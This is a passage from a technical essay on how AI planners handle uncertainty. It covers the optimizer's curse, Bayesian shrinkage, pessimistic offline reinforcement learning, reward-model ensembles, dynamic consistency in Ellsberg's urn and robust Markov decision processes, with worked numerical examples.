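A follower of Savage can accept these calculations and still see no need for a worst case. Smith and Winkler's own remedy is a prior. Suppose the planner believes, before seeing any estimates, that true values are normally distributed around $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that estimates have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayes' rule then gives each plan an expected value of

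$$E[\mu_i \mid V_i] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i - m).$$

The planner pulls each estimate towards $m$, more strongly when the estimate is noisy, and picks the plan with the highest corrected value. If the prior is correct, this removes the curse, because the corrected value is the average true value of plans with that estimate. The planner chooses using only the estimates, so the fact that a plan ranked first adds no information about its true value beyond what the estimates give. The formula does not depend on the number of plans.

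In the example, a planner that correctly believes that every uncertain plan is worth 0 has $\tau = 0$. It lowers every estimate to 0 and chooses the known plan, even after searching a million others.

The correction can also lead a planner to choose an uncertain plan that a margin would rule out. Suppose the true values of 1,000 uncertain plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as before. The highest estimate now averages 4.58. The Bayesian planner halves it to 2.29, which is the plan's true value on average. A planner that subtracts a margin of 4.45 gives the same plan an average score of about 0.13 and keeps the known plan in about 94% of such searches. Each time it does, it gives up more than 1 on average to guard against an error that the prior already accounts for.

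The result depends on the prior, however, and Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get it. In the earlier case where every uncertain plan is worthless, if the planner wrongly assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 10, it multiplies each estimate by 100/101. This reduces the highest of 1,000 estimates from 3.24 to 3.21. The planner chooses a worthless plan almost every time and overestimates that plan's value nearly as much as it would with no prior.

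A careful Bayesian would notice that the prior doesn't fit the estimates, because it predicts a standard deviation of about 10 and these 1,000 estimates have a standard deviation of about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian methods build in this check by estimating the spread of the true values from the estimates. Smith and Winkler used such a method. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian shrinkage to online experiments, where companies launch the changes that tested best and then find the gains smaller than the tests suggested. These methods work well when the plans resemble each other. A search through a learned world model is harder because it can lead to situations unlike anything in the dataset, and the spread of values in familiar situations may be little help in estimating the spread there.

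Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who rejects maxmin expected utility, argues more generally that caution doesn't need a new decision rule. He says an expected-utility maximiser becomes defensive as it learns that it faces an adversary, while a maxmin planner stays defensive however well things go.

Suppose the delivery robot gives probability $q$ to an adversary who sees its plan and then makes true whichever of the two models is worse for that plan. If there is no adversary, the robot weights the models equally. The shortcut is then worth $6 - 16q$, the main road $5.5 - 3.5q$ and staying 4. The robot takes the shortcut if $q$ is below 4%, takes the main road if $q$ is between 4% and 43%, and stays if $q$ is higher. A maxmin planner behaves as if $q$ were always 100%.

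Search has much the same effect as an adversary because it picks out the plans that the model overestimates most. A planner with a correct prior already accounts for this. A planner that relies on one fitted model could correct for it by treating its top score as the highest of many noisy estimates. The selection effect therefore shows that the common practice of treating a fitted model's scores as expected utilities is wrong, but it does not refute expected utility itself. The remaining question is whether a designer can more easily supply a good prior or a good set of models.

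### What the theory of pessimism guarantees

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call the cautious approach pessimism. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explained why the field needs it by splitting a planner's loss into parts. Take a single choice among actions, where $\mu(a)$ is the true average reward of action $a$ and $\hat\mu(a)$ is its estimate. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ is the one with the highest estimate, then

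$$\mu(a^*) - \mu(\hat a) \;\le\; \big[\hat\mu(\hat a) - \mu(\hat a)\big] + \big[\mu(a^*) - \hat\mu(a^*)\big].$$

The second bracket averages to zero, because which action is best does not depend on the data. The first bracket is the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, since the choice of action and the error in its estimate come from the same dataset. A bad action that appears only once in the data can get the highest estimate by luck.

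Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of a task. For each situation and action it does the following:

- It estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that comes next.
- It subtracts a margin, chosen so that with high probability no estimate anywhere is off by more than its margin.
- It limits the result to the range of rewards still obtainable, and then picks the action with the highest result.

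If the margins hold, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most twice the sum of the margins that the best policy would meet along its way. The margins on other policies don't affect this bound. The one-step case shows why. An action's penalised score is never above its true value, and the best action's penalised score is at most twice its margin below its true value. Any action with a higher penalised score must therefore be worth at least the best action's true value minus twice the best action's margin.

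Bad actions with little data can thus no longer mislead the planner, however many there are. For problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, Jin and colleagues proved that the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded runs, provided the data cover what the best policy does. They also proved that no algorithm can have a much better worst case. If the data do not cover the best policy, the guarantee is weak.

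Xiao and colleagues then showed that neutral and optimistic planners can have the same kind of guarantee as pessimistic ones. They studied a single choice among $k$ options, where option $i$ has a fixed number $n_i$ of past trials. A planner scores each option by its average past result plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the likelihood threshold). A negative $\alpha$ makes the planner pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic, so it favors options with few past trials. For every $\alpha$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, the largest expected shortfall over all environments is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can achieve.

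Judged only by their worst environments, optimism and pessimism are equally defensible, even when the planner has no chance to learn from the result. Suppose it has tried one of two options often and the other hardly ever. A pessimist loses if the neglected option is better, and an optimist loses if it is worse. The worst case gives no reason to prefer either loss. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no method comes close to the best possible result in every environment. For any method, there is some environment where its loss is many times larger than that of another method with an equally good worst case, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate.

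They did find two arguments for pessimism. One is that it can work with less complete data. The pessimist does well if the records contain plenty of trials of at least one good option, while the optimist needs plenty of trials of every bad one. Suppose that five of ten options, selected at random, have very many trials and the others have one each. There are 252 ways to select the five, and the pessimist's bound on its loss is lower than the optimist's in at least 251 of them. With only two options, one of them heavily tried, the pessimist's bound is guaranteed to be lower in only half of the possible selections. In simulations with up to 10,000 random environments for each number of options, the share in which pessimism did best quickly approached 1 as the number of options grew.

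This is a good argument, but a Bayesian can make it too, because it relies on a uniform distribution over which options have data. The other argument divides each loss by how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option. Of the three rules, only pessimism comes close to the best possible score on that measure. Someone who cares about the environments where the best option is hard to evaluate has no reason to divide the losses this way.

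### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

Engineers often cannot write down a utility for every outcome, so they train a reward model on examples to score outcomes. A planner that searches for high scores will exploit the reward model's errors too. A simple defence is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and score each plan by the lowest of their scores. This is maxmin expected utility over a short list of models.

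Using the lowest of several models' scores can work much better than averaging them. In the earlier example with 1,000 worthless plans and a known plan worth 1, if five reward models score each worthless plan with independent errors of standard deviation 1, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.45. But the highest of the 1,000 averages is still about 1.45, more than the known plan's 1, so a planner that uses averages nearly always picks a worthless plan. A planner that uses the lowest score does so only about 10% of the time, because all five models would have to overrate the same plan by more than 1.

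The protection depends on that independence, and models trained on the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance of each error is common to all five models, the planner that uses the lowest score again picks a worthless plan nearly every time. Errors shared between models thus weaken the defence against the optimizer's curse, even though Smith and Winkler showed that errors shared between plans weaken the curse itself. The number of models in an ensemble is therefore not a reliable measure of how much protection it gives.

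Caution over an ensemble also has a drawback when the data are poor, as Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) showed with a two-lever example in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The first lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The dataset contains only pulls of this lever, so reward models trained on it make similar predictions for the first lever and very different ones for the second, for which the ensemble's uncertainty is roughly ten times as high. The program then gets 100 pulls in the real environment. If it penalises uncertain rewards heavily enough, it pulls the first lever every time, whatever reward the second would give.

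Ni and colleagues compared the cautious program with one that maximises the average reward over the ensemble and can remember what has happened so far. This second program tries the second lever for a while and then settles on the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious program when the second lever is worse, and much better when the second lever is better. For example, if it spends ten pulls on the second lever before deciding, and that lever pays with probability 0.1, it earns 46 on average, compared with 50 for the cautious program. If the lever pays with probability 0.9 and the program stays with it, it earns 90 on average.

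The example is fair to both sides as long as a bad pull wastes only one pull. It doesn't apply to a plan that the program cannot undo. The delivery robot that gets stuck in the yard has learned which model was right, but it cannot use that knowledge during that run.

### Planners that drop the penalty

Ni and colleagues then built NEUBAY, a full planner without a penalty. It trains 100 world models and samples one for each imagined run, or rollout. Its policy has a memory and is trained to maximize average reward across the models, so it can infer during a task which model fits best.

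Without a penalty for uncertainty, a planner needs another way to limit overestimates. Many planners simulate only a few steps and then add an estimate of all later rewards, and most of the overestimation occurs in this estimate. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the estimate is weighted at 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY therefore runs long rollouts, often of 64 to 512 steps. It still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop, cutting off a rollout when its models disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. When Ni and colleagues cut rollouts off earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on one group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and severe overestimation returned.

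NEUBAY achieved the best average score so far on 7 of 33 datasets from two public collections, D4RL and NeoRL, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. On each group of tasks, at least one cautious method did better on average. On simulated walking robots, the best rival scored 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 in D4RL and 73.3 to 64.7 in NeoRL. The best rival that also learns a world model scored 28.1 to NEUBAY's 21.1 on tasks with a robotic hand, and 64.9 to 28.8 on tasks with a robot in a maze.

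NEUBAY's performance depended on the kind of data, which the average does not show. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, and on 5 of the 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. This fits the lever example, in which dropping caution helps when the recorded behaviour leaves a lot of room for improvement.

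Comparing different methods cannot isolate the effect of caution, because the methods differ in many other ways. So Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own planner, proportional to the disagreement between the models, and left the rest unchanged. For the hand and the maze, the table leaves out tasks on which the planner scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
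| Walking robots, D4RL (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | **80.4** | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking robots, NeoRL (9) | **64.7** | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | **42.2** | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze (4) | **43.2** | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, heavy penalties hurt performance, and light ones made little difference on the first group. But a penalty produced large gains on some individual datasets. It raised the score on one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2. A designer who could tell in advance which datasets need a penalty would do better than one who always used one or never did.

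The comparison has a weakness that bears directly on the optimizer's curse. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the true environment, and reported the best results. This is common practice, and the cautious methods benefit from it too. But a real offline learner cannot try its policies before deployment, so these scores show what each approach can achieve with good settings, and are weaker evidence of how it would perform with settings chosen from the data alone. The results also depend on the quality of the ensemble. With 5 models instead of 100, the average score for the first group of walking robots fell from 80.1 to 65.9. A small ensemble poorly approximates the prior and posterior that the Bayesian reply assumes.

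Löhr and colleagues report that their maxmin rule over learned credal sets avoids catastrophic decisions in classification and in reinforcement learning, with little loss in average performance. Their method keeps a wider set of plausible probabilities where the program has seen fewer similar cases. Suppose half of the similar cases in the data turned out badly, and the designer keeps every probability with a relative likelihood of at least 0.1. With ten similar cases, the plausible chance of a bad result runs from 20% to 80%. With 1,000, it runs from 47% to 53%. A maxmin planner would avoid the first gamble in many situations where it would accept the second. The method therefore makes the planner more cautious when it has less evidence, which a fixed penalty on every plan would not do. But a fixed likelihood threshold doesn't account for how many plans the planner compares, so a designer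 who lets the search run longer would have to lower it.

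## The urn with a signal: changing the plan after learning

A planner that acts in stages must revise its credal set as it learns more, and the revision can overturn its plan. A small change to Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how. After a ball is drawn, someone announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the planner wins the 100 automatically. If it isn't, the planner guesses red or black and wins the 100 if the guess is correct.

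### A plan that does not survive the news

Planning to name black is the same as taking Ellsberg's bet on black-or-yellow, and planning to name red is the same as taking his bet on red-or-yellow. The first bet has the higher worst-case value (66.7 against 33.3), so before the announcement the planner intends to name black.

Suppose the announcement is "not yellow". The usual way to revise a credal set is prior-by-prior updating, which conditions every distribution in the set on the news by Bayes' rule. If $p_B$ is the initial probability of black, then

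$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + p_B}.$$

As $p_B$ rises from 0 to 2/3, the updated probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and that of black rises from 0 to 2/3. Red is now worth at least 33.3 and black may be worth nothing, so the planner names red.

If anything, the news favours black, because it is more likely when the urn holds few yellow balls. But it changes how the planner treats the worst case. If the urn has no black balls, naming black cannot win once yellow is ruled out. That urn has 60 yellow balls, though, and the original plan wins with every one of them. Those wins keep the plan's value at 66.7 before the announcement, but the planner stops counting them afterwards.

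A planner is dynamically consistent if, after each piece of news, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. This planner isn't, and how much that harms it depends on whether it foresees the switch. Suppose it can have a bet on red-or-yellow for free, or pay 1 to wait for the announcement and then name a colour. If it doesn't foresee the switch, it pays, because it values the plan to name black at 65.7. It then names red, so it holds the bet it could have had for free and is 1 worse off whatever the ball's colour. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a similar example, and even defenders of ambiguity aversion accept that such a choice is irrational.

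Foresight removes that mistake but makes the planner averse to information. If the planner can name its colour before the announcement, it gets 66.7. If it must wait, it knows it will name red, which it now values at only 33.3. It would therefore give up as much as 33.3 to avoid the announcement, even though the information is free. Letting it toss a coin after the announcement reduces the amount it would give up to 16.7, because a toss between red and black wins half the time once yellow is ruled out, which makes waiting worth 50.

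News can do this even when it carries no information about the uncertain event. Suppose a bent coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another does the same on tails. Each bet loses 6 cents on average in its worst case, so the planner refuses either one when it is offered on its own. Now suppose a fair coin decides which bet is offered, and the planner must accept or refuse before the toss. Accepting is worth 0.5 × 110 − 50 = 5 cents on average, whatever the bent coin's chance of heads, so the planner accepts. If it could see the fair coin's result first, it would refuse whichever bet came up and win nothing, so it prefers not to look. As with Raiffa's coin, the toss works as a hedge only until the planner sees the result.

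A different update rule preserves the plan in this problem but fails in a similar one. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the rule in 1993. It keeps only the distributions under which the news was most likely. "Not yellow" was certain if the urn had no yellow balls, so the updated probability of black is 2/3 and the planner names black as planned. But suppose a yellow ball pays nothing. The best initial plan is then to name red, worth 33.3 against 0 for black, and the same update makes the planner switch to black. After "not yellow", the two problems offer identical bets on an identical urn, yet their initial plans differ, so no rule that considers only the news and the bets still open can preserve both plans. Decision theorists call that restriction on the rule consequentialism.

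### Sunk costs, refused information and commitment

Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. They call a choice rational if the person who made it would not regret it after seeing it analysed, with no new information. They argue that Ellsberg's choices may pass this test in a single decision but fail it once people see what the choices lead to over several steps.

In one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, the planner does keep to its plan. Yellow pays nothing unless the planner first pays a fee, which raises the yellow prize to 100. If the fee is 30, paying it and naming black is worth 36.7, while keeping the money and naming red is worth 33.3. The planner pays, and after "not yellow" it names black. If the fee is 40, it keeps the money, and after "not yellow" it names red. At that point, the two cases have the same odds and prizes and differ only in the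 money already spent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that ignoring sunk costs is among the first things economics students learn.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the fee is a distraction. Even with no fee, a planner whose yellow prize is 100 bets on a different colour from one whose yellow prize is 0. The fee only determines which of these positions the planner chooses. A sunk cost therefore doesn't explain the bet, but the bet still depends on what the planner would have won if a yellow ball had been drawn, even though it knows that none was. Siniscalchi dislikes that too, and would rather give up dynamic consistency than consequentialism.

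His reply about refused information is stronger. A planner that names a colour before the announcement gives up the news, but it also gets to act on its present preferences. If it waits, it will act on its updated ones. Its refusal may therefore reflect the value of commitment, just as someone who prefers a risky investment to a safe one may want the higher return, not the risk. We can isolate the value of information by supposing that the planner can commit to any plan. It can then commit to the same action whatever it hears, so the news cannot make it worse off.

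Siniscalchi also changes the example so that the news is useful. Without the news, the planner can bet only on red-or-yellow or on black alone, and the better bet guarantees 33.3. With the news, the planner can claim the prize if the ball is yellow and bet on red or black otherwise. A planner that can commit to betting on black guarantees itself 66.7, so the news raises its guarantee by 33.3. A planner that cannot commit will bet on red, which guarantees only 33.3, so it gains nothing from the news.

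Al-Najjar and Weinstein had rejected an appeal to commitment. They say that a player in a game commits to influence an opponent, and a smoker throws away cigarettes because argument does not remove the craving, but ambiguity aversion comes from a model that the decision-maker built and can rebuild. Siniscalchi answers that the debate should concern only preferences that people still hold after reconsidering their model. Someone who has done so and still knows they will want to switch plans has as good a reason as the smoker to commit in advance.

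The disagreement about what reflection would change remains unresolved for people, but for machines Al-Najjar and Weinstein have the stronger argument, because designers choose the update rule. A machine that accepts a loss to switch off its own sensors has a fault that designers can repair. The repair need not involve adopting ordinary expected utility, however, because the fault is in how the planner acts on new information, and its initial ranking of plans may be acceptable.

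### Which news the planner expects

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the charge rests on the unstated assumption that the planner considers only two possibilities, hearing "yellow" or hearing "not yellow". If the planner thinks there may also be no announcement, it would name red after "not yellow" and black after silence. Its initial preference for black then agrees with one of the choices it expects to make, and dynamic consistency does not require it to agree with both.

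In his worked example, moved to the urn, silence has a probability of 2/3 and "yellow" has a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. Hill builds the initial credal set by combining these probabilities with the sets that the planner expects to hold after each message. Under that set, red is worth at least 27.8 and black at least 0, while black-or-yellow is worth at least 52.8 and red-or-yellow at least 38.9. The planner therefore prefers red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, which is Ellsberg's pattern, and these preferences are consistent with the later choices that the planner foresees. But the set lets the probability of red range from 28% to 47%, although the planner knows that a third of the balls are red. The example shows that ambiguity aversion and dynamic consistency can coexist, but it uses a different credal set from the one that most naturally describes the urn.

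If the planner is certain that it will hear "yellow" or "not yellow", Hill's theorem requires a rectangular set, which allows a separate worst case at each step. No rectangular set produces Ellsberg's choices here. Hill infers that a dynamically consistent person who makes those choices does not expect exactly that signal.

The same reasoning leads him to a different account of why a planner might refuse information. On his view, agreeing to receive information can change the credal set before the information arrives, because it changes what the planner expects to believe later. He proves that information is never unwelcome if the credal set after agreeing lies inside the set after refusing. A planner refuses information only when accepting it would mean losing other information it had expected. For example, an investor who expects to learn one fact about a drug trial may turn down a report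 on another fact if it would replace the first, but not if the investor would learn both.

In the urn, the only rectangular sets that keep the probability of red at exactly 1/3 contain a single distribution, so the planner would have to settle on one probability for black just because it will receive an announcement. A person's beliefs might shift in that way, but a credal set that engineers fit to data should not, because the data do not depend on whether the planner will later receive an announcement.

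### What each remedy gives up

A planner that expects the announcement can commit to its first plan, choose a plan that takes its later choice into account, or use an update rule under which it will still prefer the first plan.

| Remedy | Colour named after "not yellow" | Guaranteed value at the start | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bind itself to the first plan | Black | **66.7** | Freedom to act on its updated preferences |
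| Plan around the later choice | Red | 33.3 | The first plan, or money to avoid the news |
| Let the update depend on the plan | Black | **66.7** | One credal set for each body of evidence |

Philosophers call a chooser resolute if it sticks to its first plan, and sophisticated if it treats its own later choices as fixed and plans around them. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson find resolute choice hard to justify for the urn. They compare the urn with tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets a good. The toss gives each person a fair chance, and going back on the result would destroy that benefit, so there is a lasting reason to stick to it. The urn provides no such reason. Before the announcement, the plan to name black has a known 2/3 chance of winning, which gives someone who wants known odds a reason to adopt it. Afterwards, the chance could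 be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so they no longer have that reason when they must carry out the plan.

Bradley and Stefánsson therefore accept the switch and instead reject the assumption that a plan carried out in steps is worth the same as a single bet with the same payoffs. If a chooser cares about the odds it faces when it acts, the timing of news matters in itself. This is a coherent defence of a person's preferences, but it offers little to a designer who cares only about results, because the plan to name black pays the same as a bet on black-or-yellow whichever ball is drawn.

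Hanany and Klibanoff keep the first plan by changing the update. Siniscalchi describes roughly how their rule works, and the urn shows it step by step:

- Find the distributions under which the first plan, naming black, was best at the start. They are those with at least 30 black balls on average.
- Find the plan's lowest value under those distributions after the news. It is 50.
- Update every distribution in the original set that gives the plan at least that value, and discard the rest.

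The updated probability of black then ranges from 1/2 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1/2, so the planner names black willingly. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the approach by discarding fewer distributions, only those with fewer than 15 black balls. Red and black then tie at 33.3, so a planner that must name a colour can keep to the plan, but one that could toss a coin would still abandon it.

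They object that the planner discards distributions because they would upset its plan, even though the evidence doesn't count against them. The rule also can't help the planner find a plan, because it needs one to start. Siniscalchi sees nothing illogical in this dependence on the plan, which he regards as the purpose of the approach, but another consequence troubles him. Suppose the urn has 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the announcement is "not yellow". If yellow would have paid nothing, the planner plans to name red and keeps its whole set of distributions, so the probability of red lies between 1/2 and 1. If yellow would have paid a prize, naming black is among the best plans. To carry it out, the planner must keep only the distribution in which all three colours are equally likely, which puts the probability of red at exactly 1/2. The same news about the same urn leaves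 one planner with ambiguity and the other with none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity reflects a lack of information.

### When news widens the credal set

Before the announcement the planner knew that the probability of red was 1/3. Afterwards it knew only that the probability was somewhere between 1/3 and 1. Statisticians call it dilation when learning something makes a credal set less definite in this way. Grünwald and Halpern (2011) repeat an example from Walley in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. It might always match, or always differ. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is 1/2. Once somebody has seen the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

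Dilation can reasonably describe what somebody knows and still lead to worse decisions. Grünwald and Halpern consider a planner that must predict whether an outcome will be 0 or 1. It knows that 1 has probability 2/3, and it will first see a signal whose connection with the outcome is completely unknown. Before seeing the signal, the best rule it can choose is to always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. But after either signal, prior-by-prior updating allows the probability of 1 to be anything from 0 to 1, so the planner tosses a coin, which is wrong half the time. It knows in advance that it will do this whichever signal it sees.

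They prove a general condition under which some rule that ignores the signal is minimax-optimal, meaning that no other rule has a lower worst-case expected loss. For every distribution of the outcome that the planner considers possible, the credal set must also contain a joint distribution in which the outcome has those same probabilities and is independent of the signal, so the planner can never rule out that the signal is pure noise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Ellsberg's urn fails it, because the announcement is about the ball itself, yet the best advance plan chooses black whatever the announcement. In other problems, the best advance rule uses the signal but does not follow the updated set.

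Grünwald and Halpern attribute the disagreement between the advance rule and the updated rule to two different games against an opponent who picks a distribution from the set. If the opponent must pick before the signal, the advance rule is optimal, and it remains optimal after the signal arrives. If the opponent may pick after seeing the signal, prior-by-prior updating is optimal from the start. In the urn, this second opponent could wait for "not yellow" and then decide how many black balls there had been. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit of dealing with others who can rig the odds, though Siniscalchi doubts that such a habit could explain results from so many different groups of people. A planner's choice between the rules depends on whether anything in its surroundings can still change in response to the signal. The urn's contents are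 fixed before the draw, so there the updated rule guards against a change that cannot happen.

A numerical version of another of their examples shows how much value a machine can lose this way. The delivery robot can cross the yard, which is still worth 30 if the yard is passable and −50 if not, or stay, which is worth 4. A light at the gate shows green or amber, and the robot has two models of what the colours mean. In one model, the light is green 99% of the time, and the yard is passable 99% of the time on green and 1% of the time on amber. The other model swaps the colours. Under both models, the overall chance that the yard is passable is 98%, so a plan to cross whatever the light shows is worth 28.4.

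Now the robot sees green. Under one model, the yard is almost certainly passable. Under the other, it is almost certainly blocked and crossing would be worth −49.2, so the robot stays. It would also have stayed if it had seen amber. A robot that foresaw this would accept a loss of up to 24.4 to have somebody disconnect the light.

Prior-by-prior updating goes wrong here because the model that makes green a bad sign gave green only a 1% chance of appearing, yet the update still counts that model as fully as any other. If the designers instead keep only models whose likelihood is at least a tenth of the best model's, and repeat the test after each observation, the robot drops that model and crosses. This fix works less well for the urn. A planner that must name one colour goes back to black only if the threshold is above 1/2, and that same threshold would disrupt the plan to name red when yellow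 pays nothing.

### A machine whose designers can fix its policy

Designers can commit a machine to a plan in advance, which people often cannot do for themselves. They can compare whole policies before the machine starts, choose the one with the highest worst-case value, and have the machine look up its action after each signal. In the urn example, the machine names black. The designers never gain by keeping news from the machine, because they can always choose a policy that ignores it. Bradley and Stefánsson's worry about resolute choice is also much weaker here, because the people who want the result judge the policy at the start, and the machine needs no new reason to follow it.

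The main obstacle to planning everything in advance is the size of a complete policy. If a machine receives 20 yes-or-no signals in turn, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the policy needs an action for each. An expected-utility planner can wait, update, and work out only the branch it has reached. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that this can be exponentially easier than finding the best plan for every branch in advance. This is an advantage of having a single prior, and a maxmin planner generally has to give it up to stay dynamically consistent.

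Many machines therefore replan as they go. They can keep to the original plan if they solve the original problem again with past actions held fixed and score each remaining action by the worst case of the whole policy. That score includes what the policy would have earned on branches that did not occur. After the signal "not yellow", naming black still scores 66.7 and naming red still scores 33.3. The machine must therefore record the value of those other branches, and infra-Bayesian agents do this as part of their update.

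Sometimes the machine has no good plan to return to, because the guarantee that justified its first policy no longer applies. This can happen when the machine observes something that was impossible under every model in its set, when its operators change the utilities, or when it faces an opponent who reacts to its signals and whom the original set left out. The designers then need a new credal set before the machine can calculate a new worst case.

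## Robust Markov decision processes: choosing the worst case at every step

Designers can keep a maxmin planner to its original plan by fixing a complete policy in advance, but complete policies soon become too large to write down. Engineers usually instead enlarge the credal set until planning one step at a time gives the same answer as planning everything in advance. The larger set makes the calculation easy, but it can make the planner guard against dangers that cannot occur.

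### The robust Bellman equation

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next state after each action, and the reward for each move. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

In a robust Markov decision process, a credal set replaces each list of next-state probabilities. Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) established the standard way to solve them. Write $C_{s,a}$ for the plausible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The value $v(s)$ of each state then satisfies

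$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P \in C_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for moving to state $s'$, and $\gamma\,v(s')$ is the discounted value of carrying on from there.
- The sum averages these amounts over the next states, using one plausible distribution $P$.
- The minimum takes the distribution in $C_{s,a}$ that makes the average lowest.
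- The maximum picks the action whose lowest average is highest.

If every $C_{s,a}$ contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning algorithms. A planner can solve it without listing complete policies. It starts with any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of the error.

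The calculation is correct if the credal set is rectangular, meaning that any plausible distribution for one state and action can occur together with any plausible distribution for another. The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle, the value of $x$ does not restrict the value of $y$.

In economics, Epstein and Schneider (2003) had already connected rectangular sets with dynamic consistency. When the set is rectangular, a plan's worst-case value today is the lowest expectation, across the models in the set, of its worst-case value tomorrow. So if one plan will be at least as good as another after every possible piece of news, it is at least as good today. This removes the preference reversal that the announcement about the yellow ball caused.

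### A wind that stays the same

Suppose the wind blows left with probability $w$ at each of two steps, and right otherwise. The planner knows only that $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.8 and is the same at both steps. A plan earns 50 if the wind blows left at step one and another 50 if it blows right at step two. Its expected value is $50w + 50(1-w) = 50$ for every $w$, because a lower $w$ reduces the expected payoff at step one by as much as it raises the expected payoff at step two.

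A rectangular set lets $w$ differ between the two steps. Working backwards, the planner finds that step two is worth at least 0.2 × 50 = 10, which makes the whole plan worth at least 0.2 × (50 + 10) + 0.8 × 10 = 20. This assumes a left wind has a 20% chance at step one and an 80% chance at step two. If the planner can have a safe 40 instead, it chooses the 40 and gives up 10 on average.

Keeping $w$ the same at both steps avoids this loss but can cause a larger one if the planner replans. Suppose that after step one the planner can exchange the second bet for a guaranteed 15.

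| Plan | Lowest value with one shared $w$ | Lowest value with a fresh $w$ at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both bets | **50** | 20 |
| Keep the first bet, then take 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Take the safe 40 | 40 | **40** |

With a shared $w$, the planner turns down the 40 and starts on the two bets. Seeing one gust of wind doesn't rule out any value of $w$, so after step one the second bet may be worth only 10, and the planner exchanges it for 15. It has given up a safe 40 for a guarantee of only 25. The rectangular planner takes the 40. A planner that could commit to its first plan would guarantee itself 50.

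The guarantee of 20 is correct if the wind's probabilities can change between steps or if an opponent controls them, but it may be too low if they are fixed. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the general point that one unknown model, fixed from the start, may pose a different problem from separate uncertainty about each transition.

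Engineers often build the set by letting the probabilities for each state vary within some distance of an estimate, which makes it rectangular. This is cautious even when errors in the estimates are independent. If each of two estimates has a 5% chance of being off by the maximum allowed, the chance that both are is only 0.25%, yet the planner assumes that both are whenever that lowers the plan's value.

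### Ellsberg's urn made rectangular

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The chance of hearing that a drawn ball is "not yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance that the ball is red given that announcement. The two chances are linked because more black balls make the announcement more likely but make red less likely once it has been made. Their product is always 1/3, the known chance of red.

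To make the set rectangular, the planner must allow every pair of values from the two ranges. The chance of red can then be anything from 1/9 to 1.

| Bet | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | **33.3** | **11.1** |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red-or-yellow | 33.3 | **33.3** |
| Black-or-yellow | **66.7** | 0 |

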